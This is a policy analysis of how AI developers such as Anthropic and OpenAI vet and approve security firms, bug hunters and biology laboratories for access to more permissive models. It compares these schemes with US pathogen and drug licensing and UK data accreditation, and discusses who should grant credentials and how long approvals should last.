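OpenAI's guidance has no list of accepted certificates like Anthropic's, and it sets no target times. Reviewers may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities and its planned defensive work. OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk and intended use, as well as the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than its honesty, so it resembles the ranking of defenders under differential access. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. A company that wants Red has to go through its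 OpenAI account representative, which is probably easier for a large customer than for a small one.

A published list lets both small firms and impostors know roughly where they stand before they apply. Unpublished criteria are harder to game, but also harder to prepare for or dispute. If the developer checks evidence at its source, publishing the list seems better, because knowing that a registry entry counts doesn't help anyone forge one.

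Individuals need a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting turned on and at least one physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard before they can start OpenAI's identity check. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than Biometric Update reported.

A security key is a small device that stores a secret that never leaves the device. When the user signs in, the website sends a new challenge and the device signs it using the secret. A thief who has only the password can't produce the signature, and a signature made for a fake website won't work on the real one. OpenAI doesn't count a passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager as a security key. When the user registers a key, it must supply signed information about its model, so that the user can't register software as a security key.

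This is strong protection against theft but not against lending, since an approved user can hand the key to someone else. It can also lock out careless users. Someone who loses every means of signing in can start again with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait, but someone who has lost the recovery keys too may lose the account for good.

Organisations go through a separate process. They must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red, and by default can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from approved network addresses.

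They also sign a contract. Under OpenAI's undated terms, the customer guarantees that its application is true and must report any material change to it, and failing to do so is a serious breach. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, may not share or sell that access without written consent, and is responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and keys. If it suspects unauthorised use, it must tell OpenAI immediately.

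The customer also indemnifies OpenAI. For example, if an employee of the water company uses the approved account to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues OpenAI, the water company pays OpenAI's damages and legal fees. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to such a clause.

The indemnity gives a company with assets and a reputation a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it doesn't prove anything about the applicant. A shell company can sign the same promise and have nothing to pay with. The indemnity therefore works best on the customers OpenAI was least worried about, and it may put off small honest firms that can't afford unlimited liability.

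### Biology programmes

OpenAI's programme for biology approves only organisations. Applicants have to provide verifiable evidence of their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, along with a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Approval covers OpenAI's general models, and organisations that want its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes a scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls.

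The mission test is better than a free description of the work because a reviewer can compare an applicant's stated mission with public facts. Questions about viral proteins fit the work of a vaccine institute, while a logistics company would need to explain why it was asking them. But the test can't identify a researcher at the institute who means harm, because that person would have the right employer and a plausible reason for almost any question about viruses.

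OpenAI asks the institution to control its own insiders. The form asks it to confirm that it has misconduct policies and a way to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel. It should also have basic controls against insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, which stops any one person from controlling a sensitive process alone. The institution must put a named person in charge of watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. It must also report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and it gives the same kind of indemnity as cybersecurity customers do.

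Most of these are boxes that the applicant ticks. Naming a person is probably the most valuable of them, because it gives OpenAI someone to call and gives that person a reason to take the job seriously.

An affiliation shows that an institution takes responsibility for a scientist, but it doesn't show what she will ask a model to design. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for checks on biological design tools, would hold institutions accountable for their scientists, to deter misuse and make it easier to trace. It would also screen the tools' outputs, partly by searching for similarities to known biological sequences, and monitor users for behaviour that doesn't match their declared research.

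Anthropic opened its strongest models to biologists later than to security teams. In late August 2026, it was still blocking professional biology and drug development queries on its Claude Fable models, which left researchers in these fields with the less capable Opus models. It said it was working with the US government on a programme that would let life sciences professionals use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Neither announcement explains what part the government plays in choosing participants. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

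### Three applicants

The bug hunter works alone and lives on bug bounties. She applies to Anthropic as an individual from a paid account, with her passport, her phone and a paragraph about her work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and if it approves her, her access turns on automatically. Anthropic treats independent bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need the extra approval that client work requires.

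Individuals can't go beyond Defense Access, so she can't use Claude to develop a full exploit, however good her record is. She could earn less as a result if a company pays more for a working demonstration.

At OpenAI, an applicant has to buy a security key before she can begin. She also needs a personal account, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on employer-managed accounts. If she passes, she gets Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

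OpenAI allows her to test only systems that she owns or has explicit permission to test. A company's bounty rules give her that permission, within the limits they set. Neither developer's application steps include a check on each target, so if she exceeds those limits, the developer will find out only from monitoring or a complaint.

The testing firm has five employees and registered 14 months ago. Clients pay it to attack their networks. Two of its testers hold OSCP certificates, and one of them has a CVE credit from before he joined. That credit is in his name, not the firm's, so it doesn't satisfy Anthropic's shorter list, and the firm uses the route for smaller firms instead. It qualifies with its registration, website, the two certificates and a redacted report from the spring. It must apply from an Enterprise or API account and attest to the Red Team security controls, including background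 checks on its staff.

Suppose the firm applies on Monday 7 December 2026. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm will have Defense Access by 9 December and Red Team Access by 21 December. The new rule on API keys takes effect on 15 December. The firm can't use its access for clients until Anthropic approves its "managed service", which takes about another week. It can request this approval as soon as it holds any tier, so the two reviews may overlap. Under that approval, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model or see its raw output. The earliest realistic date for a client test is therefore 21 December, but Red Team reviews are running late, so it will probably be January.

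If the firm had registered nine months ago, it would have to wait three more months or earn one of the items on the shorter list, such as a single CVE credit in its own name. It would also have failed if one of its two certified testers had left before it applied. The one-year rule probably doesn't stop many criminals, because they can buy a company that someone else registered years ago.

OpenAI is a worse fit for the firm. Its rules restrict Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and exclude "externally offered security services", which is all this firm sells. OpenAI allows tests on other people's systems with explicit permission, so the exclusion seems to be about selling the service rather than who owns the system. For client work, OpenAI refers companies to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

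The virology laboratory is part of a university and works on influenza vaccines. The cybersecurity programmes would not help it, because Anthropic's approval under them leaves the biology safeguards in place. The professor who runs the laboratory could register for Anthropic's free plan for scientists, which is open to verified lead researchers at academic and non-profit institutions and lets them add their staff. That verification is for the free subscription, and Anthropic kept the restrictions on biology when it announced the plan. For Mythos 5.2 she would need approval through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

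In an application to OpenAI, the professor's purpose clearly fits her university's mission. Her authority is harder to establish because a professor usually can't accept an indemnity on behalf of her university, so its contracts office has to be involved. A public university may be able to use the exemption for government bodies, but a private one has to accept the indemnity or give up the application. The university probably already has misconduct policies, but it may not have anyone whose job includes watching for insider threats among people who use an AI model.

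The university's biosafety committee can supply some of the evidence. At the University of Vermont, for example, the committee sets the process for lead researchers to assess and attest whether proposed work may involve dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. It also records their answers and makes sure any required oversight takes place, according to the University of Vermont's *Research Protections Office (RPO)*. A record like this would show OpenAI that people who understand the laboratory's experiments have given them some scrutiny.

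It would be weaker evidence about how the laboratory uses a model. The committee relies partly on the lead researcher's attestations, and it mainly reviews biohazardous materials and the research around them. A junior researcher who asks a model how to alter a virus has handled no material and may not have proposed an experiment, so the committee may have nothing to review.

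## Choosing who grants the credential

When Anthropic approves a penetration testing firm, much of the evidence comes from other organisations, such as Persona and the bodies that certify testers. Anthropic is still the issuer, the body that grants the credential, because it makes the decision. A university, a professional body or a government agency could do the checks instead, and the developer could accept the result.

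Each possible issuer sees a different part of an applicant's life and has its own reasons to approve or refuse.

### Five possible issuers

| Issuer | What it can observe | What it gains or loses by approving | Who can hold it to account | Whom it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its own models, account history, whatever the applicant sends | Gains a customer; loses reputation if the customer causes harm | Customers, the press, regulators | Small or unknown applicants, when reviewers are busy |
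| Identity-checking company | Documents, faces, company registers | Earns fees; may lose the contract if it passes forgeries | The developer that hires it, data protection authorities | People without an accepted document |
| Applicant's institution | The applicant's job, project and colleagues | Gains from the applicant's work; may lose its own access | Developers, funders, regulators | People with no institution, or an obscure one |
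| Professional or accrediting body | Skill, working methods, complaints from clients | Earns fees; loses standing if its members misbehave | Its members, and those who rely on its certificate | The self-taught, newcomers, people who can't afford it |
| Government agency | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Gains little; takes the blame for a bad approval | Courts and legislators | Many foreigners, people with old convictions |

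Only the developer can see how an approved user uses the model. If a firm says it tests hospital networks and then asks how to break into a foreign bank, the developer has a record of those requests. But the developer knows little about what users do elsewhere. It won't learn that a tester was fired from his last job for stealing client data unless someone reports it.

An identity-checking company only checks that applicants are who they say they are. It couldn't be the only issuer of credentials for risky access, because an attacker who applied under his own name would pass. The company also works for the developer, which wants quick results and few complaints from customers. The developer therefore has to say in the contract how many forgeries it will tolerate, as well as how fast the checks should be.

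An institution knows much more about its researchers. A head of department can tell whether a virologist really works on influenza, and may have heard if her colleagues are worried about her. But the department benefits from her work, while the damage from a bad decision would mostly fall on strangers. A developer that relies on institutions therefore has to make sure they lose something if they approve the wrong person.

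Accrediting bodies have an incentive to be lenient, because the people they judge pay their fees. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. People eventually stop buying a worthless certificate, but that may take years. Medical licensing is a stronger system, since a US doctor who loses her state licence can't lawfully practise in that state, while a security tester who loses a certificate can still work for any client who doesn't ask for one.

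A government agency can search records that no company can see. Its officials get little credit for a prompt approval and a lot of blame for a bad one, so they have reason to be slow. Courts and legislators can in principle correct them, but may act too late to help. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 ended after 18 days, only a week after a customer sued.

### The dispute over developers as gatekeepers

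In most current programmes, developers grant the credential. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the power this gives them over security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure and now also compete on access to models. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

There is a good case for letting developers decide who gets access. A developer has tested the model and can see which requests its classifiers block, so it can tell whether an access tier is too narrow for the work meant to be done under it. It can change the rules within days, without waiting for a legislature. It also has a lot to lose if an approved user carries out an attack with its model.

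The case against letting developers grant approval is that approval gives a firm a commercial advantage. Suppose two equally skilled firms bid to test a bank's network, but only one is approved to use a model that finds in a day the flaws that the other's staff take a week to find. The approved firm can charge less and still make more money, so the developer has more or less chosen the winner. If the developer also sold security services, it would be deciding whether to approve its own competitors.

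*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Security was an obvious reason to choose them, since a flaw in their products can affect a large part of the world's computers. They are also the sort of companies that any developer wants as customers or suppliers. Axios observed that selective access lets developers make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, but an outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

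*Expanding Project Glasswing* sets out Anthropic's plan to give priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers, in the United States and overseas. These priorities are sensible, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to set them.

Applicants who are refused Red Team Access have little recourse. Meeting the published criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Someone it turns down can apply again after seven days, which gives them a chance to fix a broken link or add a missing certificate. Reapplying doesn't help much if the reviewer misjudged the evidence, because the same company handles the new application and the programme's rules don't provide for an outside appeal.

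Competition between developers partly substitutes for a choice of who grants the credential. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to roughly fifty organisations, while OpenAI offered a weaker model to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. A small firm without access to Mythos could therefore still try OpenAI, but so could an impostor. A developer that loses customers to a more lenient rival also has a reason to relax its checks.

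Gatekeeping continues when a government makes the decision. In June, the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer a preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request. A company left off either list could not have learned from the word "trusted" how to get onto it.

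Developers have expertise in judging which requests are dangerous, but no special expertise in deciding which of two honest security firms deserves a head start, so the complaint against them is much stronger on the second decision. A developer could keep control of the technical limits and let an outside panel set, or at least review, the order in which honest applicants get access.

### Know Your Scientist: institutions as issuers

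*Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 proposal on biological design tools by two Georgia Tech researchers and one at Yale Law School, would move much of the decision to the applicant's employer.

The proposal responds to weaknesses in screening what these tools produce. Users can get around keyword filters. Similarity searches compare a new design with known pathogens, so they miss dangerous designs that resemble none of them. No current method can reliably predict from a sequence alone whether a protein will be toxic or help a virus cause disease. The proposal would therefore have whoever hosts the tool also consider whether to trust the person requesting the output.

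A scientist would apply through her institution, which could be a university, a hospital research centre, a government laboratory or a company's research division. The institution would confirm her identity and role, judge whether the proposed use was legitimate, and vouch for her. The host would then grant access if the institution was on its list of trusted institutions.

Each host would draw up its own list of institutions. A host could consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, whether it receives federal research money that comes with oversight, and how well it has followed the rules before. The standard would rise with the risk of the tool. A host might ask for only modest assurance before granting access to a small protein model, but might open a model that designs whole genomes only to institutions with a proven ability to supervise such work.

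Hosts would have to refuse anyone on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organisations and restricted trading partners, and anyone convicted under laws on biological weapons.

After approval, the host would continue to screen outputs as the scientist worked. The search tools would be no better than before, but a reviewer could now compare a suspicious result with the scientist's stated purpose. Suppose an AI tool produces a protein that resembles part of an influenza virus. If the scientist develops influenza vaccines, the reviewer could clear it. If she said she was analysing mitochondrial genomes, the DNA in a cell's energy-producing structures, she would need to explain the result, and the host could withhold it in the meantime.

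The host would also monitor behaviour over time, since a patient attacker might make only requests that look harmless individually. Flagged outputs and unexpected access patterns would count towards a threshold, and a person would review any case that crossed it before the host suspended anyone.

A user who lied about her purpose or evaded the safeguards would lose access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for such users, or failed to deal with their misconduct, could lose access for everyone it employed. Hosts would share lists of excluded users and institutions, so that an exclusion from one tool would also apply to the others.

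It makes sense for the university to vouch for the scientist and for the model's host to monitor her prompts. The university knows her, while the host has never met her and would judge her character badly. The host can already see what she types, but the university can't, so it would be bad at monitoring her.

The penalty for institutions is harder to get right. Suppose a university has 400 approved scientists and one of them misuses a tool. If the host cuts off all 400, it punishes 399 people who did nothing wrong and loses 400 users, so the university may doubt that the host would do it. If the university believes the threat, it has a reason to hide any misconduct it discovers before the host does. Reserving the penalty for repeated failures reduces both problems. A host could reduce them further by using smaller penalties, such as suspending one laboratory, and by being more lenient with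 institutions that report their own problems.

The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. It leaves review times, appeals and the exact test for trusting an institution to each host. It acknowledges that a well-funded state could set up a front institution, that an approved insider could probe the limits slowly, and that none of the checks work on tools anyone can download.

### A researcher without an institution

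Under *Know Your Scientist*, a computational biologist who has left her university and now designs plastic-degrading enzymes at home would need an institution to sponsor her. The institution could apply on her behalf, but it would have to vet her and her project and take responsibility for supervising her.

Her old department would be the natural sponsor, but its lawyers will probably advise against it, however much her former colleagues like her. The department gets no grant or publication from her enzyme work, and its reputation suffers if she misuses the tool.

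The proposal looks mistaken in treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. Suppose 1,000 people without institutions look for sponsors, and two of them mean harm. Institutions refuse 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 70 percent of the honest ones, mostly because sponsoring outsiders is a nuisance. They then refuse about 699 honest people and, on average, 1.8 malicious ones. The malicious share is 0.20 percent among all applicants and 0.26 percent among those refused, so a refusal gives the host almost no information about the enzyme designer.

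The paper argues that independent researchers have little need for the most dangerous tools, because most biological designs have no practical use until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an affiliation or a collaborator. This is fairly convincing for a tool that could help design a pandemic virus, but less so for one that designs enzymes. It hardly applies in cybersecurity, because a bug hunter can test a suspected flaw on her own laptop. A rule that recognised only institutions would shut out the independent researchers to whom Anthropic now gives Defense Access.

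Belonging to an institution may not be enough to get approval if the host has never heard of it. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform for pandemic preparedness and intends to check users more strictly for riskier tools. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe two expert meetings on the subject, one of them in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about "legitimate institutions" to consider context and to be overseen by representative and transparent bodies. A public laboratory in a poor country may have no federally funded research and no American-style biosafety committee, but it may also be the user that most needs the platform in an outbreak.

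Hosts can avoid part of the problem by not requiring an institutional affiliation for the lowest level of access. The All of Us programme of the US National Institutes of Health, which holds health data on more than 750,000 participants, works this way. According to *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a researcher who accepts terms online can see aggregate data with identifying details removed, without anyone first verifying her institution. To see records of individual people, she needs a verified affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement. If design tools had a similar arrangement, the enzyme designer could use low-risk models in her own name and look for a sponsor only when her work required a riskier one.

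### Three existing licences

Governments already run licensing schemes for materials and data that are both useful and dangerous. The US scheme for pathogens began after a microbiologist gave false reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria in 1995. In 1996, Congress passed a law on the transfer of such agents, and it strengthened the law after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers 63 agents and toxins and had 230 registered organisations in 2024, according to its *About Us* page.

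A scientist must apply through her employer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page, the employer's "Responsible Official" adds her to the organisation's registration and passes on an identifying number. She completes a form, the official reviews and signs it, and the employer sends it to the FBI with her fingerprints. The FBI then searches its records for any of the legal bars to access. These bars, listed in the program's *FAQ* on the assessments, include a conviction for any crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture makes the final decision.

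According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on registration, the organisation needs its own certificate, which names the permitted agents, activities, people and rooms.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers doctors, researchers and companies that handle controlled drugs. The fees below come from DEA's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020), and the other registration terms follow the Controlled Substances Act. The UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who want to use confidential official data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The accreditation terms are those of 2024.

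| | Dangerous pathogens (US) | Controlled drugs (US) | Confidential official data (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CDC or Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | DEA | UK Statistics Authority |
| Test | A legitimate need for access and no legal bar; the organisation's safety and security plans must also pass | For a doctor, state authority to handle the drugs and a registration consistent with the public interest | A relevant degree or research experience, a training course with an assessment, and a signed declaration |
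| Fee | Police usually charge for taking fingerprints | $888 for three years to dispense; $296 a year for research | Normally none |
| Term | At most three years, for people and organisations | Three years to dispense; one year for research | Five years |
| Tie to employer or site | Both: named people may work in named rooms | Site: a separate registration for each principal place of business | Neither, but each project needs approval and the work takes place in an accredited secure setting |
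| Sanctions | Corrective plan, suspension or revocation; civil penalties; referral to the FBI | Suspension or revocation; fines; prosecution | Suspension or loss of accreditation; up to two years in prison for unlawful disclosure |

### What the pathogen licence can teach

The pathogen licence is the most tempting model for granting the riskiest kinds of AI access. In both cases, a fairly small group of specialists needs something that could kill many people, and their employer is in the best position to notice when one of them starts behaving oddly. Naming one official responsible for the site is a good idea, and OpenAI has already adopted a weaker form of it for its biology programme.

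The graduated penalties are also worth copying. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, inspectors can require a plan to correct the problems, stop the work of a single lead scientist or close a single area, suspend the whole organisation, or revoke its registration. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, according to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*. Actual payments can be much smaller, as when a Wisconsin laboratory paid $30,000 to settle allegations that it had given two people without current approval access to select agents, according to HHS-OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022). Graduated penalties give a university a reason to keep its list of approved people accurate without making it fear that one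 lapse will end all its research.

It is harder to say how many dangerous people the checks keep out. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people and had 8,902 active individual assessments. An assessment lasts up to three years, so if a third of them came up for renewal in 2024, the programme made about 3,000 renewal decisions, plus those on new applicants, and refused at most about 0.6 percent. The check may catch few people, or employers and applicants may filter out the obvious cases first. The programme has had no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003, which is encouraging, but such thefts might have been rare anyway.

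The analogy with anthrax fails mainly because of location. Anthrax is kept in a freezer in a numbered room that an inspector can ask to see, and the organisation can count the vials and record who goes in. A scientist can use an AI model from home or from a hotel, and she can use the same model for her dangerous research and her expenses claim, so a certificate naming rooms would restrict very little.

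Remote use of a model is easier to monitor than laboratory work. A host can record every request to its model, subject to privacy agreements, and use software to check continuously for trouble. The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, carried out 196 inspections in 2024, fewer than one per registered organisation, and depends heavily on laboratories' own records between visits. A host can also end access within moments, whereas a laboratory that loses permission to work with a pathogen still has the pathogen, and the programme has to let the laboratory store it securely until someone removes it.

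The law also regulates physical materials much more tightly than information. As Judd points out, the programme controls possession of the agents but not access to their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. A model's answers are much more like those sequences than like physical samples. A scientist's approval to access the agents is decent evidence that she has no disqualifying record, but it wasn't designed to show that she should have a model's help in redesigning them.

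Some of the legal bars would also work badly for AI access. A rule that disqualified anyone with a serious conviction would permanently exclude a researcher who was convicted of hacking as a student, even though she may now be a valuable defender. The Federal Select Agent Program requires foreign applicants to be in the United States before it will assess them. That makes sense for people who will enter an American laboratory, but for a model that people use worldwide, it would exclude nearly everyone abroad.

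### What drug registration and data accreditation can teach

Drug registration resembles the lower access tiers more closely. Many ordinary professionals need controlled drugs for routine work, and the danger is that some of the supply is diverted. The DEA doesn't assess a doctor's medical skill, because the state that licensed her has already done so. An AI developer could rely on professional bodies in the same way if the security profession had a licence that its members needed.

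Since the early 1990s, registration fees have fully funded the DEA programme that prevents diversion of controlled drugs. An issuer funded by fees might be tempted to approve too many people, but doctors can't apply to a rival agency instead of the DEA. The temptation would be stronger for companies competing to sell credentials for AI access.

The analogy fails because a stock count can't reveal that someone has passed on a model's output. A pharmacy can compare the tablets it received with the tablets it dispensed, and a shortfall shows that something has gone wrong. An approved user who passes an answer to a criminal still has the answer, so there is no shortfall to find.

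The British data scheme offers the best guide to hosted models, because it never relies on accreditation alone. Secure research environments usually follow the Five Safes framework, which considers the people, the project, the data, the setting and the outputs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such environments to protect dangerous pathogen data. It explains that approved users bring their code to the data and may take away only results that have passed a risk check.

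A hosted AI model could work similarly. The provider would approve the user, accept a stated project, keep the model on its own computers and screen its outputs. A dishonest researcher who gained approval would still have to get past the other three protections.

The comparison is weakest on the project and the outputs. A researcher studying wages can describe her project in advance and wait for someone to examine her tables. A security team responding to an attack may need hundreds of answers in an afternoon and can't know beforehand what it will ask. Statistics are also easier to check. If a table shows only one person in a village with a rare disease, the checker can spot this and remove the cell. Nobody can yet reliably tell that a new protein is dangerous by looking at it, which is why *Know Your Scientist* focuses so much on the user.

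### Combining several issuers

Most existing licences divide the approval work between several bodies. For access to pathogens, the employer confirms the need, the FBI searches its records and a health or agriculture agency decides. The employer can stop a scientist's access at any time if she no longer needs it. If the agency refuses an applicant, she has 180 days to appeal, which is more than most applicants for AI access have.

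Anthropic's programme is mixed too, though the company remains the issuer. Anthropic describes the US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access as a collaboration but doesn't publish who decides if the two disagree. It should, because a refused company needs to know whose decision to challenge.

Government involvement makes most sense for the top tier of access. Officials may know whether a contractor has authority to test a power grid, and may have intelligence about the people behind the contractor. There are also few enough applicants to examine closely. The FBI's pathogen checks cover about 9,000 people at a time. A similar effort might be manageable for the top tier of a cybersecurity programme, but not for every programmer whose request a classifier has blocked. *Know Your Scientist* takes a similar view of biology. It would reserve federal vetting of individuals for the riskiest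 models, and warns that this would need dedicated money and staff.

Adding issuers can increase either wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals, depending on how the developer combines their decisions. If an applicant must satisfy all five kinds of issuer, and each independently refuses 2 percent of honest people by mistake, nearly 10 percent of honest applicants will be refused by at least one. If any one of four credentials is enough, as it is for established testing firms in Anthropic's Red Team tier, and an impostor has an independent 5 percent chance of obtaining each, he has about a 19 percent chance of obtaining at least one.

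A developer can avoid both results by asking each body only about what it can observe. For the university virology laboratory, an identity company would check the professor's passport, and the university would confirm her post and her project. The government would compare her name with its exclusion lists and investigate further only for the riskiest tools. The developer would set her access tier and monitor how she used it. If she has no passport, she can use another document, and the check on her project stays just as strict. If the university later reports that the project has ended, the developer can withdraw her access without asking her to prove her identity again.

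## Setting how long an approval lasts

A developer can withdraw access at the end of a project only if it learns that the project has ended. Every approval relies on facts that may change after someone checks them. Suppose the five-person testing firm gets Red Team Access in January 2027. In March, one of its two certified testers leaves. In June, a new owner buys the firm. In September, a thief steals a tester's signed-in laptop and uses Claude to look for a way into a bank's systems.

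Anthropic could learn of these changes in three ways. It could let the approval expire on a fixed date and make the firm qualify again. It could review the approval after events such as a change of employer, owner or purpose, or a security lapse. Or it could monitor the firm's use of the model continuously.

With a one-year expiry date, the renewal in January 2028 would reveal the tester's departure ten months late and the sale seven months late. The thief would have finished long before then. But an expiry date doesn't depend on anyone remembering or choosing to report a change. It also closes accounts that their owners have forgotten.

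A review after an event could deal with the departure and the sale within days, if Anthropic heard about them. The firm is the obvious source, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects to lose its access. Outside sources can supply some of this information. The British company register, Companies House, sends free email alerts to anyone who follows a company, so a provider could learn of a new director without relying on the firm.

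Monitoring is most likely to catch the thief, because the account's requests would change abruptly. It would probably miss the sale, since the same staff would keep doing the same work for a while. A tester who attacked real targets between authorised tests would also be hard to detect, because both kinds of work produce similar requests.

### What the AI programmes do

As of early December 2026, approvals under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology have no published expiry date. OpenAI's biology form refers to an "access period" without giving its length. Anthropic's approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the approval to the uses the applicant described and makes it subject to ongoing monitoring. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the approval if the activity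 goes beyond those uses. Neither the email nor the rules for the three tiers introduced in October give an end date. By contrast, the licences for pathogens, controlled drugs and confidential data all last between one and five years.

The closest thing an approval has to an end date is the retirement of the model it covers. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers with approved access must move to another model by then. The removal ends their access but doesn't involve rechecking them.

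Anthropic wants smaller testing firms to document work from the past 12 months, evidently because it thinks evidence becomes outdated. Yet its published rules don't require a firm to submit newer evidence after approval. If the five-person firm qualified with a report from the spring of 2026, its access in January 2029 could still be based on that report. Similarly, Anthropic accepts only an unexpired ID and says that prompts for verification may appear during routine integrity checks, but it sets no interval for repeating identity verification.

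OpenAI relies more on its customers to report changes. Organisations in its cybersecurity programme must report material changes, and the terms also make it a serious breach not to report in writing any change to the information on the form. Read literally, this includes a new telephone number. The person who signs also promises to write immediately on learning that anything is out of date. The biology terms contain the same duties.

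Most customers will probably ignore a duty this broad or interpret it for themselves. A short list of changes with a deadline for each would be easier to follow. For example, customers could have a week to report a new owner and a day to report a security breach. Anthropic's programme page mentions no general duty to report changes, though applicants also accept separate terms, which may include one. Anthropic doesn't let applicants edit an application after they submit it.

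OpenAI can also start a review itself. It may require new documents before it lets a customer continue, or attach new conditions, "in its sole discretion". It could therefore run yearly renewals without changing the contract. But optional reviews are a weaker safeguard than a fixed renewal date, because a busy team can postpone them indefinitely.

### Losing an approval and getting it back

An individual approved for OpenAI's Daybreak can lose access by turning off Advanced Account Security or by having no qualifying hardware key left on the account, according to OpenAI's help page as updated in mid-November 2026. They keep their ChatGPT account and chats. To regain access, they have to correct the settings, pass the identity check again and wait for OpenAI to review their application, which it may refuse.

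OpenAI asks for a new identity check only when an account lost eligibility because of its security settings. This looks harsh for someone who just removed an old key before registering a new one, but someone else could have taken over the account while the protection was off, and the original passport check can't show who controls it now. A lapsed subscription can also end eligibility, but it doesn't trigger a new check because it isn't evidence of who is using the account. Losing a key and starting account recovery doesn't in itself end the approval. Users can avoid most of these problems by registering a second hardware key in advance.

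The same page describes a milder outcome, in which OpenAI suspends a user's access over her security settings but she remains identity-verified. OpenAI doesn't explain which lapses lead to suspension and which to the loss of approval. A suspension may interrupt a bug hunter's investigation for only a few minutes, while losing approval may mean she has to apply again with no guaranteed result.

In August 2026, OpenAI's help page said the company had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual members. OpenAI apologised and emailed them to ask them to verify again. It would judge them under its current requirements and didn't promise to restore anyone's access. At the time, the process allowed no retries or appeals.

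Three users described their cases in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had held access for more than a month when it disappeared without notice. By this user's account, support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and advised reapplying. The new check found the account ineligible or the identity unverifiable, and support said it could not restore the old result or change the new one.

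OpenAI didn't make clear in its statement what the fault was. The fault may have let through people who should have failed, in which case OpenAI was right to remove at least some of them. Or it may have affected people who had qualified properly. The user in the thread couldn't tell which group they were in. By mid-November OpenAI allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one, but support staff still couldn't override a decision.

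A provider should treat a recheck after its own error differently from one after a security lapse, because the users haven't done anything and the provider has no new evidence against them. Unless the error probably let impostors through, the provider could leave access on for two weeks under closer monitoring while users repeat the check. A person could then review every case where someone passed the first time and failed the second. The group was described as "limited", so this shouldn't take many hours.

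### New security rules for people already approved

A provider can also raise its standards for users it has already approved, but it must then give them a deadline to comply. OpenAI announced several deadlines for its hardware-key rule.

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI said that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. That setting also accepted passkeys stored in software. A stricter rule, which requires a physical device, had a deadline of 1 September, according to Biometric Update in July and OpenAI's help page in August. On 1 September, the key maker Yubico (2026) announced that the requirement had begun. But the help pages that OpenAI updated in November gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026.

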